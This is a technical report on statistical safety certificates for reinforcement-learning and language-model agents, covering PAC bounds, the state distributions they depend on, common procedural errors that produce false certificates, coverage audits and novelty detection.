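# Safety certificates that hold only on the certified agent's own state distribution

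## What a safety certificate covers and where its states come from

A safety certificate for an AI agent states an upper limit on how often the agent fails and the conditions under which that limit holds. Engineers issue such certificates for simulated robots, game-playing programs and agents built on language models. Many are based on running the agent many times, counting the failures and calculating how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. This method needs no access to the agent's internals, so it suits neural networks, whose weights nobody can read like program code, and products that a vendor delivers only as a remote service.

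A limit obtained this way applies to the situations that arise when this agent acts in this environment. A different agent will bring about different situations, and an opponent, or a builder who changes the environment, may do so too.

Control engineers also use "safety certificate" to mean a function that assigns a number to every state of a system. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines it so that, from any state with a number of zero or above, some sequence of control inputs keeps the system out of danger. The function classifies each state individually, regardless of how often it occurs. When the function is a neural network, approximation errors invalidate the proof, so engineers rely on statistical evidence from test runs instead. One of the tutorial's case studies uses a million two-second simulations of a small race car to support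 a 1% limit on the share of starting states marked safe that are actually unsafe. This report covers certificates based on that kind of statistical evidence.

### States, policies and episodes

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting. At each step, the agent observes a state (such as a robot's sensor readings), selects an action and moves to a new state (Steier, 2025, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*). The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. The *environment* is whatever responds to the action, such as the warehouse floor, the other players or the file system. An *episode* is one complete run of a task, lasting at most T decisions.

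Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, take the natural state of a language-model agent to be the whole transcript (every prompt, tool call and reply so far). Two long episodes are unlikely to share a transcript, so the agent has helped to write almost every state that occurs late in an episode.

How a policy shapes its own states is easiest to see in the probability of a single episode, which is a product of alternating factors:

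P(episode) = μ(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

Here μ(s₀) is the chance that the episode starts in state s₀, π(a|s) is the chance that the policy picks action a in state s, and p(s′|s,a) is the chance that the environment then moves to s′. Summing this product over all episodes that pass through a given state at step t gives the chance of being in that state at step t. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) averages these chances over all T steps to get the policy's *state distribution*, which is how often each state occurs when that policy acts in that environment. Because π appears at every step of the product, changing the policy at one step can change the odds of every later state. Usually p is unknown, so nobody can calculate the state distribution. As Ross and colleagues note,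 one can only sample it by running the policy, and the records from such runs are called *on-policy data*.

In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert. Suppose the copy errs in 0.1% of the states that the expert visits, and a run lasts 100 steps. If the copy kept to the expert's states, it would average 0.1 mistakes per run. But its first mistake may put it in a state the expert never visited, where the 0.1% error rate no longer applies. The worst case grows with the square of the run's length, so the copy can average up to 10 mistakes per run when it acts on its own.

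Language models can show a similar feedback. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a list, then rewrote the models' earlier answers to make a chosen share of them wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The effect persisted in larger models but not in models that reason at length before answering, so the strength of this feedback also depends on the policy.

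### The five parts of a certificate

A complete certificate names a failure event, a policy, an environment with its starting conditions, a failure bound ε and an error probability δ.

The failure event classifies each whole episode as failed or not, and how it is defined can decide the result. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tests frozen policies that an evaluator can query but not inspect. One policy for a simulated walking robot failed at its task in 1.5% of 10,000 episodes but exceeded its safety budget in 99.8%. Counting only safety violations would also mislead, because an agent that ends every episode immediately never breaks a safety limit. GS and colleagues therefore count an episode as a failure if the agent misses its goal or exceeds the safety budget.

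Counting steps instead of episodes would yield far more data points, but the steps are not independent. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) makes this point about language-model agents, where each step depends on the context before it. Episodes are independent if each one starts afresh from an independently drawn state.

Naming the policy takes care because it depends on more than the model's weights. In an agent that uses tools, surrounding software formats the transcript for the model and converts the model's output into an action, so *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) treats the model and this software as jointly producing the policy. Replacing the software creates a new policy even if the weights stay the same. So does changing the model version or a setting such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of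 words is. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, computes separate confidence intervals for one model and one prompt at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the test record stays fixed and only the environment's rules differ. The feared event is that an agent completes a dangerous task with four milestones. Evaluators start the agent just before each milestone, ten times per milestone, and it never succeeds. At 97.5% confidence, this record supports the claim that a deployed agent's chance of finishing the whole task is at most 1% over up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but over only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures also depend on an assumption that the audit does not test, which the paper calls the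 transport assumption: at every point in deployment, the agent's chance of passing a milestone must be no higher than its chance from the evaluators' prepared states.

The last two parts, ε and δ, belong to a way of stating guarantees that goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) and is now called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Approximately" refers to ε, the certified upper limit on the probability that an episode contains a failure. "Probably" refers to δ. A sample of episodes may happen to contain unusually few failures, and δ is the upper limit on the chance that the sampling procedure yields a false bound. Confidence is 1 − δ and describes the procedure over many uses, so 95% confidence means that at most one use in twenty would produce a false bound. It doesn't mean that this robot has a 95% probability of being safe. High confidence also doesn't make a large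 ε acceptable, because whoever deploys the agent decides separately how much risk to tolerate.

The meaning of ε in a PAC guarantee varies. According to Steier's survey, a PAC guarantee in most of reinforcement learning means that an algorithm will probably find a policy whose total reward is within ε of the best possible. Such a policy can still crash if the reward puts little weight on crashes. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) uses the safety version, which bounds the probability of a violation in the next run, given a set of earlier runs with none.

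### A robot with two corridors

Suppose a warehouse robot has to cross the building, and at one fixed step of every episode it chooses between a wide corridor and a narrow one. In the wide corridor it crashes with probability 0.0001, in the narrow one with probability 0.2. Policy A takes the narrow corridor in 0.05% of episodes. Its crash probability is therefore

0.0005 × 0.2 + 0.9995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0002,

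or about 0.02% of episodes. Half of that risk comes from a corridor that A hardly ever enters.

The operator, who knows none of these numbers, runs policy A for 3,000 episodes. The chance of no crashes is about 55%. If there are none, the operator can certify with 95% confidence that the crash probability is at most 0.1%, because a robot that crashed more often would get through 3,000 episodes without a crash less than 5% of the time. With all five parts written out, the certificate reads: policy A, in this warehouse with both corridors open and the usual starting positions, crashes in at most 0.1% of episodes, with an error probability of 5%. The claim is true because the real crash rate is one fifth of the limit.

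The records behind the certificate contain little data from the narrow corridor. A clean run of this length includes, on average, only about one trip through it. Four in five trips through the corridor are safe, so one safe trip gives the operator very little evidence about the risk there. This hardly matters for policy A, which so rarely goes there.

### Three ways the bound stops applying

The arithmetic behind the 0.1% is correct in all three of the following cases. The mistake in each is to apply the certificate to a policy or an environment it doesn't cover.

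The operator retrains the robot, perhaps to shorten its routes, and the resulting policy B takes the narrow corridor in 30% of episodes. The corridors are as dangerous as before, but B crashes in about 6% of episodes (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.0001), which is 60 times the certified limit and 300 times A's true rate. Cloete and colleagues explain that an update changes the distribution from which the runs come, so a guarantee for one policy does not carry over directly to the next. Statisticians can sometimes estimate a new policy's risk by reweighting old records, but a single trip through the narrow corridor provides little data to reweight. The problem recurs often for language-model agents because operators replace the underlying model every few months. Baheri and Wei point out that verification tied to a specific policy then has to start again.

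Using a certificate can also change the policy. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the state is a single number x, and the system is safe as long as x stays at or above zero. An initial policy always pushes x upward, so every run is safe. From those runs the engineer obtains a valid bound on the error of a mathematical model of the system, then designs a new controller that uses the bound as its safety margin. But the model has the direction of the control's effect backwards. Near zero, the new controller applies a control that would raise x according to the model but lowers it in the real system, taking x out of the safe region. The error bound was valid for the policy that produced the data, but using it created a different policy with different errors. Mirzaeedodangeh and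 colleagues describe this as a circular dependence between the controller and its evidence.

If an adversary parks a pallet across the wide corridor before every episode, policy A takes the narrow corridor each time and crashes in 20% of episodes, even though the robot and its software are unmodified. In the product above, the policy's factors π are the same as before, but the adversary has changed the states in which the robot applies them. Wang and colleagues warn that bounds from test runs become void when the environment or the "interaction mode" changes, and they include this case in their warning. Adding some blocked-corridor episodes to the original test would not solve the problem, because the certified figure would then depend on how often the tester blocked the corridor, and an adversary could block it before every episode.

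**A novel state.** Some months later the warehouse installs a ramp. None of the 3,000 episodes contains a ramp, so the records give no crash probability for it, high or low. Policy A may handle it perfectly or tip over at the first attempt. (With the blocked corridor there was at least a trip or so to go on.)

GS and colleagues measured how much unfamiliar inputs can affect failure rates. They ran one frozen policy for a simulated robot that has to reach a goal, using 10,000 episodes per condition. Under normal conditions, the policy failed in 2.9% of episodes, with a certified limit of 3.3% at 90% confidence, so it passed their 5% threshold. When they added random noise to the sensor readings and actuators, it failed in 68% of episodes and the limit rose to 69%. Noise on the actuators alone had left the limit at 3.4%, so the increase depended on the altered sensor readings. Each limit is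 sound for its own environment, but a buyer who saw only the 3.3% limit would not know that the policy fails far more often when its sensors are also noisy.

This trouble can also arise when states already in the records become more common. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer a request only when they are confident enough, and restricts its formal guarantees to the distribution used for certification. In one data set, 6.25% of the requests in the evaluation pool fell outside the system's scope. When that share rose to 30% and the system kept its old acceptance rule, only 75.3% of the answers it gave were correct.

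## Issuing a certificate from the agent's own runs

The warehouse operator ran policy A 3,000 times, saw no crash and certified a limit of 0.1%. The calculation is simple, but whether the result means anything depends on what the operator decided before the first run, so the order of the steps matters as much as the formula.

### The steps in order

The operator first specifies what counts as a failure and how long an episode may last. If the agent has a goal to reach, not reaching it within the time limit counts as a failure. Cloete and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without touching a hazard, allowing up to 100 decisions per episode. By the end of training the robot needed about 14 on average, so they cut the limit to 21 and collected the certifying runs under the new limit. A run that needed 30 decisions to reach the goal safely would therefore count as a failure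 in the certificate, although it would have been a success during training.

Next, the operator freezes the policy, including its software and settings, until the last run ends. If the agent keeps learning during the test, the runs come from different policies, and the count does not apply to any one of them.

Each episode then starts from a state drawn independently from the certificate's starting conditions. GS and colleagues also draw new noise for every episode, so that nothing carries over. For a language-model agent, a fresh start means deleting any notes, files or memories from earlier episodes.

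The operator fixes the number of episodes N in advance, runs all of them, counts the failures k and only then computes the bound.

### From a count to a bound

Take the clean record first. If the policy fails with probability p and the episodes are independent, the chance that all N succeed is (1 − p)^N. This chance shrinks as p grows, so a policy with a failure rate above ε gets through cleanly with probability below (1 − ε)^N. The operator therefore picks ε to make that probability equal to the error probability they can accept:

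(1 − ε)^N = δ, which gives ε = 1 − δ^(1/N) and N = ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

If this ε is certified only if none of the N runs fails, the probability of issuing a false bound is at most δ, whatever the true failure rate is. At 95% confidence and small ε, N is roughly 3/ε.

When the record contains k failures, the same argument works with "k or fewer failures" in place of "no failures". The bound is the value of ε that solves

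Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i) = δ,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the N episodes fail. Statisticians call the result the Clopper–Pearson bound, and standard software computes it. A single crash in the operator's 3,000 runs would have raised the limit from 0.1% to 0.16%.

The formula holds for any N, so GS and colleagues prefer it to the textbook interval based on the bell curve. The width of that interval depends on the observed failure rate, so if no runs fail, the width is zero and the certified failure rate would be exactly 0%.

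The table gives the number of episodes needed for 95% confidence. The last column is for an agent that runs one-minute episodes one at a time.

| Failure bound ε | No failures | One failure | Two failures | Running time, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 1 hour |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 | 21 days |
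| One in a million | 2,995,731 | about 4.74 million | about 6.30 million | 5.7 years |

A limit ten times lower requires ten times as many episodes, but raising the confidence requires far fewer extra episodes. Cloete and colleagues use an error probability of one in ten million, which, with no failures, takes only 5.4 times as many episodes as 95% confidence does. Their roughly 10,000 runs gave a limit of 0.9%. With no failures, the limit would have been 0.16%, so some of the runs must have failed. Working the formula backwards gives about 45 failures, an observed rate of around 0.45%.

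Requiring zero failures takes the fewest episodes, but it rejects many good policies. A policy that fails in 0.2% of episodes, one-fifth of a 1% limit, still has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 299 episodes and being rejected. If the operator plans 628 episodes and allows two failures, the chance of rejecting the same policy falls to 13%. With a larger test, a policy can also pass with an observed failure rate closer to the limit. For a 5% limit at 90% confidence, GS and colleagues calculate that a policy can pass with no failures in 45 episodes or with 50 failures in 1,202 episodes, an observed rate of 4.2%.

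### Certifying several conditions at once

A buyer often wants to know how an agent performs under several conditions, each with its own bound. If each bound has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least one of nine is false can be far higher. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed overall error probability by the number of bounds. It works because the chance that any bound is false is at most the sum of the individual chances. Nine bounds with an error probability of 1.1% each are therefore all true with at least 90% confidence.

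GS and colleagues apply this correction to their black-box tests. They trained policies with four algorithms in each of three simulated environments, then ran every policy for 10,000 episodes under each combination of noise levels, with nine levels per type of noise. Without noise, the best policy for the walking robot failed in 0.81% of episodes, and its limit was 1.04%. The best policy for a small car failed in 4.60%, and its limit was 5.10%, just over their 5% threshold. If they had certified the car under only that condition, the same number of failures would have given a limit of 4.88%, and the car would have passed.

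Their certificates were much looser for reward than for failure. The policy in the third environment, whose failure limit was 3.3%, had an average reward of 21.72, but the certified lower limit on that average was −278. A failure is either 0 or 1, whereas the bound they use for rewards has to allow for every total an episode could produce. That range was so wide that 10,000 episodes were far too few to give a tight limit.

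### When the same data also shaped the design

The two formulas above are the simplest case of the *scenario approach*, which control engineers use to choose a design that has to cope with random conditions. The engineer samples N scenarios and adjusts the design until it meets the requirement in all of them. A clean record is weaker evidence in this case, because the engineer tuned the design to produce it. For convex problems (roughly, those in which any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable), the extra cost depends on m, the number of adjustable quantities:

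N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + m).

*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to fit a function that certifies whether a system stays in its safe region for one more step. The paper sets ε at 0.25% and δ at one in a million. At those settings, the zero-failure rule would require 5,520 samples for a frozen design. Fitting five quantities raises the number to 15,053, and fitting the 129 quantities in the paper's largest example raises it to 114,253.

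They certify that at least 95% of the states in the safe region have at least a 95% chance of leading to another safe state. (If a random state leads out of the region with probability at most 0.25%, no more than 5% of states can have an exit probability above 5%.) To check one two-dimensional example, they simulated 1,000 next steps from each of a million states and saw no exits. The method issued no certificate for a predator-prey model that does leave its safe region.

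The 95% figure is a share of the region's volume, because Wu and colleagues sample states uniformly instead of running the system and recording where it goes. They argue that the guarantee can be applied again at every step, since a state's safety depends on its location and not on how often the system visits it. That is true of each individual state, but nobody knows which 5% the certificate leaves out, and a system could spend most of its time there.

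Neural policies are out of reach of the formula. Even the small networks that GS and colleagues tested, with two hidden layers of 64 units, have more than 4,000 weights, and fitting them is not a convex problem. *PAC-Bayes* bounds replace the parameter count with a measure of how far the data moved the design. Before seeing the data, the engineer fixes a probability distribution ρ₀ over networks, called the prior. After seeing the data, they may choose any other distribution ρ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

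kl(observed loss ‖ true loss) ≤ (KL(ρ ‖ ρ₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / N,

where both losses are averages over networks drawn from ρ and lie between 0 and 1. KL measures how much ρ differs from ρ₀, and kl does the same for two percentages. If the data hardly changed the distribution, KL is small and the true loss has to be close to the observed one, however many weights the network has. The certificate then covers a network drawn at random from ρ, which is a different policy from the single network most people would deploy.

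The method is useful when runs are scarce. In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) trained agents for five simulated robots, froze them and recorded 100 episodes from each. They used these episodes to fit a second network that predicts the agent's return (its total reward, with later rewards counting for less). They then bounded the prediction error and measured it on 100 new episodes. For fully trained agents, the bound from their most elaborate method was between 1.5 and 3 times the measured error. For one poorly trained hopper, a one-legged robot, it was 18 times the error. That method splits the data into six parts and uses each part to improve the prior for the next. But a simpler variant with a single split gave a lower bound for 20 of the 25 fully trained agents.

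None of these figures is a failure rate. A robot that falls over at the same point in every episode has a very predictable return, so it could get an excellent certificate of this kind. Someone with a frozen policy and a fast simulator is usually better off running new episodes and counting the failures.

### Agents trained for many tasks

A single policy may have to work in many environments, such as warehouses with different floors and layouts. Uncertainty arises because the tester has seen only some of the warehouses and has run the robot a limited number of times in each. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) accounts for both sources of uncertainty in one certificate. For each sampled task, which here is a warehouse, the method computes a Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the policy's success rate. It then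 counts how many of these limits fall below a chosen standard and uses the count to bound the probability that the policy's success rate on a new task will fall below that standard. The calculation allows for a few of the limits being wrong by chance.

In their grid world, an agent has to cross one of two slippery bridges, and each task sets its own slip probabilities. They sampled 200 tasks and ran the policy 1,000 times on each. At best, the agent would succeed in all 200,000 runs. With their settings and 99% confidence, their formula would then certify that the agent succeeds at least 99.1% of the time on about 93% of new tasks from the same distribution. More runs per task would raise the 99.1%, but raising the 93% requires more tasks.

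They also tested two simulated walking robots whose mass and size varied, and a navigation agent given instructions as logical formulas. For comparison, they estimated the true curves from ten million runs per environment. The certified curves stayed below the estimated ones in all four environments and were closest to them where the policy was most reliable.

### How a correct formula produces a false certificate

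If a team trains until the agent handles all 299 of its practice episodes, the record will be clean whether the true failure rate is 0.1% or 10%, so the zero-failure rule does not apply. Most training episodes also come from earlier versions of the policy. The certifying episodes must therefore be new ones, run after the policy is frozen.

Specialists make subtler versions of this mistake. Wu and colleagues correct a theorem about black-box systems from an earlier paper that two of them co-wrote. The theorem's proof used the same samples at two levels of the argument, but the second level needed fresh ones.

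Choosing among candidates has a similar effect. Suppose a team has 20 candidate policies, each of which fails in just over 1% of episodes. It tests each on 299 episodes and certifies whichever one comes through clean. Any single candidate has a 5% chance of doing so. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 does is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

The certificate states 95% confidence, but the procedure behind it would issue a false certificate almost two times in three. Running every candidate on the same 299 starting states correlates the results, which may change that figure. The only limit that holds in every case is 20 × 5% = 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

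The Bonferroni correction works here too. Each candidate gets an error probability of 0.25%, and a clean record of 299 episodes then supports a limit of 2.0% instead of 1%. To keep the 1% limit, the team needs 597 clean episodes from the candidate it certifies, and it has to plan for 597 per candidate because it can't know in advance which one that will be. It usually takes fewer episodes to choose the winner by any method and then run only that policy for 299 new episodes. Doubling all 20 tests would take 5,960 extra episodes.

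The comparison by GS and colleagues would need a small adjustment of this kind, because their correction covers the nine noise settings for each policy but not the choice among four policies. A buyer who picks the only policy that passed in the third environment should divide the error probability by 36 instead of 9. This raises the policy's noise-free limit from 3.28% to about 3.4%, and the policy still passes.

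Stopping when the count looks good is harder to spot, because every number in the final report can be correct. A tester plans 299 episodes and sees one failure. The table allows one failure in 473, so the tester runs another 174. After a second failure, the tester continues to 628 episodes, and after a third, to 773. Each of these plans has a 5% error probability if chosen in advance. But a policy that fails just over 1% of the time has about an 11% chance of passing at one of the four stops, and every further stop adds to that chance.

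The tester can fix N and keep to it, or announce the four stops beforehand and divide δ among them, which raises the number of clean episodes needed at the first stop from 299 to 437. A *confidence sequence* is more flexible. It provides a bound after each episode, and all the bounds are true together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the tester can stop at any time. Wu and colleagues suggest this technique to repair a related mistake, in which a method uses the full error probability at several stages of one argument instead of dividing it among them.

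The last error is to count steps as if they were episodes. Suppose the warehouse floor is wet in 5% of episodes, and on a wet floor the robot misjudges its speed and drives too fast at every step. A tester records 20 episodes of 1,000 steps each and sees no speeding. If the tester treats the steps as 20,000 independent observations, they will conclude with 95% confidence that the robot speeds in at most 0.015% of steps. The true figure is 5%, more than 300 times as high. There is a 36% chance that all 20 episodes take place on a dry floor, so this method gives a false bound at least that often. Counting episodes instead gives a limit of 14% of episodes, which is much looser but consistent with the true rate.

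Repeated runs on one task can mislead in the same way. Schnitzer and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes on each of 200 grid-world tasks, and all the runs on a task share its slip probabilities. The 200,000 runs are therefore not independent draws for bounding the chance of failure in a single episode on a new task. As the researchers point out, the standard bounds would allow only one run per task. If none of those 200 runs failed, the upper limit on the chance of failure would be 1.5% at 95% confidence. Treating all 200,000 runs as independent, again with no failures, would give 0.0015%.

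Some methods use individual steps anyway and try to account for the dependence. Tasdighi and colleagues keep every third or fifth step and apply a formula that assumes independent data. This reduces the correlation, but a walking robot's posture still depends heavily on its posture five steps earlier, so the stated confidence is not fully justified.

Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026) give a more careful treatment in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*. Their PAC-Bayes bound on an agent's expected return includes the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps after which the starting state no longer affects where the agent is likely to be. The safety margin grows with the square root of the mixing time. A mixing time of 1 amounts to assuming independence, and a mixing time of 1,000 makes the margin about 32 times as wide as that. In tests on four simulated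 robots, they computed the bound repeatedly during training, and it tightened as the policies improved.

The mixing time is unknown for such robots. Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how quickly the correlation between successive rewards fades. They keep the largest estimate so far as a precaution, because an overestimate only loosens the bound, while an underestimate makes it tighter than the data support. A tester who counts whole, independently started episodes doesn't need to estimate the mixing time.

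## Finding the states that the runs missed

Policy A takes the narrow corridor in 0.05% of episodes, so the chance that 3,000 episodes include no trip through it is 0.9995^3000, or about 22%. In that case the operator holds a valid certificate but has no evidence about the most dangerous part of the warehouse. The operator can't detect this gap from the failure count, because the corridor adds zero failures whether the robot crossed it safely or never entered it, and so has to look at where the robot went.

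### Counting visits before release

A coverage audit begins with a list of states that engineers consider relevant to safety. For each one, the operator counts the episodes that include it and applies the zero-failure formula to those episodes alone. Suppose the 3,000 episodes were clean and the audit found the following visits:

| State | Episodes that include it | Limit on crashes in such episodes (95% confidence) |
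|---|---|---|
| Wide corridor | 2,999 | 0.1% |
| Person crossing the robot's path | 300 | 1.0% |
| Wet floor | 150 | 2.0% |
| Narrow corridor | 1 | 95% |
| Ramp | 0 | no limit |

Each limit holds on its own. The Bonferroni correction, needed if all of them are to hold together, would loosen them further.

The certified 0.1% is an average over episodes, so it can't be used to fill in the lower rows. If a state occurs in a share d of episodes, an overall failure bound ε limits the failure rate in those episodes to ε/d. For a state that occurs in 10% of episodes, the limit is 1%. The narrow corridor occurs in 0.05% of episodes, which gives 200%, so the certificate sets no limit there. Policy A could crash on every trip through the corridor and still meet its certificate, with an overall crash rate of about 0.06%.

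The robot would need about 40,000 episodes to make twenty trips through the narrow corridor on its own. The operator can instead start it at the corridor's entrance. If the true crash rate is 20%, the chance of twenty clean trips in a row is only about 1%, so an afternoon of staged tests would almost certainly expose the danger. The staged starts must resemble real arrivals in speed, load and anything else that affects the outcome. This is the transport assumption that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe.

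An audit of this kind covers only the states on the list, so it misses any that nobody anticipated, such as a ramp that hasn't been built yet. A classical estimate due to Good and Turing gives some idea of how much is missing. The operator sorts the episodes into kinds, counts the kinds that occurred exactly once, and divides that count by N to estimate the chance that the next episode will be of a new kind. If twelve kinds occurred once in 3,000 episodes, the chance is about 0.4%, four times the certified failure bound. The estimate depends on how finely the operator sorts. For a language-model agent whose state is the whole transcript, almost every transcript occurs once and the estimate is close to 100%, so the auditor has to group transcripts by something coarser, such as which tools the agent called. The estimate also assumes that the environment stays the same, so it doesn't account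 for changes such as next month's building work.

### Why safer policies leave less evidence of danger

An operator might hope to replace some of this counting with a program that predicts which states are dangerous. Many methods for training safe agents already include one, in the form of a neural network that learns from the agent's own violations. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, describe a difficulty with this that they call the safety paradox. As the policy improves, its runs contain fewer violations, so the network has fewer examples of danger to learn from. Its predictions get worse, and a policy trained on them can become less safe again. (A certificate based on counting failures does not use such a network, so the paradox leaves it intact.)

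The network's target is a score for each state x,

F(x) = average of γ^N,

where N is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is a number slightly below 1. In the experiments γ is 0.97, so a state that always leads to a violation in 10 steps scores 0.74, one that leads there in 100 steps scores 0.05, and one that never does scores 0.

To analyse the error, Yang and colleagues suppose that someone estimates F(x) by starting K independent runs from x and averaging. If N has mean μ and variance σ², the average relative error is at most

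|ln γ| × σ/√K + (ln γ)² × σ²/γ^μ.

This requires μ and σ² to be finite, so a policy that starts from x must be certain to violate the constraint eventually. A safer policy takes longer to get there, which raises μ. A second theorem shows that σ² also rises for states far from a violation. It assumes that some measure of distance to the violation changes by a limited amount per step, and that the time the agent takes to cover the first part of the approach is only weakly correlated with the time it takes to cover the rest. It also requires both policies to have at least a 50% chance of moving closer to the violation at every step. The theorem therefore describes states from which an agent is drifting toward a violation, such as a skid, and mostly doesn't apply to the ordinary states of a good policy.

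The proof also shows only that the bound grows, not that the actual error does. The bound's second term does not shrink as K increases, although the true error of an average does, so the bound can be far too pessimistic. Yang and colleagues illustrate their argument with a random walk. Suppose an agent starts ten steps from a cliff edge, and one policy steps towards the edge with probability 0.9 while a safer one does so with probability 0.6. The average time to the fall rises from 12.5 steps under the first policy to 50 under the second. With 100 runs and γ = 0.97, the bound rises from about 2% to about 520%, while the actual average error rises from about 0.6% to about 5%. (These figures use the standard variance for such a walk. The variance in the paper's appendix is ten times too large in this case, because it multiplies by the square of the distance instead of the distance.) So the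 paradox occurs in this example, but it is much milder than the bound suggests.

Their remedy is to train a second policy to reach violations as quickly as possible, with a penalty that keeps its actions close to those of the first policy. When the first policy's states look safe more than 95% of the time, the second policy collects half of the data in its place, so the total amount of data stays the same. Training then reweights each record by how likely the other policy was to produce the actions that led to it.

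Yang and colleagues tested this in 14 environments from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks with safety limits. In most of them, the second policy raised the share of violating records about tenfold. On a task where a robot drives to a goal past hazards, violating steps per episode fell from an average of 0.61 to 0.09, and for a one-legged hopper with a speed limit they fell from 2.23 to 0.33. Reward hardly changed on the driving task and rose slightly for the hopper. On a task where the robot pushes a box, violations fell from 0.78 to 0.44, but results varied so much between training runs that the drop may be due to chance. The network's errors also clustered more tightly around zero in the four environments where the team measured them.

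When Yang and colleagues doubled the permitted difference between the two policies, average violations over eight environments rose twentyfold, mostly because of one task. The method should be run in a simulator, since its second policy drives through hazards on purpose. Its results also don't bound the probability of failure, because an average of 0.09 violating steps per episode could mean one bad step in 9% of episodes or nine bad steps in 1% of them. A certificate would have to distinguish between these cases.

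### Generating scenarios near the edge of the records

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use a learned model of the states the agent has visited to look for states the runs missed. The model is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. Similar states get similar lists, so the model can produce new states from small changes to the lists of old ones.

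The method first trains a policy for 100,000 episodes and fits the autoencoder to the images the policy encounters. From 1,000 recorded runs, it then draws two boundaries in the compressed space, one around the states that look safe by a strict standard and one around those that look safe by a lenient standard. States between the two boundaries are "tentatively unsafe". The method generates close neighbours of these states, finds recorded runs that passed through them, and trains the policy for another 100,000 episodes from the starting points of those runs. With a configurable simulator, an expert could also place the agent directly in the generated states.

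Prashant and Easwaran give lower and upper limits on the probability of a violation, at 99.9% confidence. After the extra training, the range fell from 11–41% to 9–18% for a simulated four-legged robot, and from 21–48% to 10–15% for a cart balancing a pole. The same amount of ordinary training gave 20–45% for the robot and 21–43% for the cart, so the choice of starting points made a clear difference. Training against a gradually strengthening adversary did nearly as well as the extra training, with 9–24% and 10–19%.

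These numbers are more useful for comparing training methods than as certificates. They come from a simplified formula that gives a limit of exactly 0% when no run fails and the boundary has one adjustable parameter, whereas the full theorem gives 0.69% for 1,000 such runs. Even if correct, an upper limit of 15% is far higher than most operators would accept. Retraining also produces a new policy, and Prashant and Easwaran assume that its sampled runs are representative of its runs in deployment. Their method improves coverage only of the kinds of states that the agent has already encountered, because an autoencoder trained on data without ramps is unlikely to generate one.

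### Detecting novel states in service

Some gaps will remain at release, so the operator needs a way to notice when the robot enters one. The usual tool is a novelty score, which is high when the current state is unlike the states in the records. The operator can compute it with a density model, which learns how common each kind of state and action is in those records.

A score for the present moment may arrive too late. Suppose the narrow corridor leaves no room to turn round. Its entrance is a familiar state, because the robot passes it in every episode, and by the time the surroundings look unfamiliar the robot is already inside. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, calls such states irrecoverable. Her remedy, the Lyapunov density model, scores an action by the rarest state or action that the agent will have to pass through if it takes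 this action and then does its best to stay on familiar ground. The calculation starts from the ordinary score, −log P(s,a), and repeatedly replaces the score G of each state and action with

max{ −log P(s,a), lowest G available in the next state }.

If entering the corridor is fairly common in the data but every continuation is very rare, the entry gets the high score of its best continuation, so the alarm can go off while the robot can still take a different action.

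The alarm threshold sets how much unfamiliarity the operator will tolerate. Kang tested thresholds on a simulated hopper that had to reach a target. The hopper fell over after entering states where its learned model was wrong when the minimum permitted density was too low, and it stood still when the minimum was too high. The detector is a network trained on the same records, so its scores also become less reliable in unfamiliar states. Kang's analysis shows that a weaker guarantee of staying near the data still holds despite such errors.

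The operator can set an alarm threshold with a statistical guarantee on false alarms, using any novelty score. The operator runs policy A for 3,000 new episodes not used to build the detector, records the highest novelty score in each, and sets the alarm to go off above the largest of these 3,000 scores. By the zero-failure rule, the alarm will then go off in at most 0.1% of future episodes, with 95% confidence, as long as the policy and the environment stay the same. For a more sensitive alarm, the operator can use the 31st-highest score, which raises the limit to about 1.4%.

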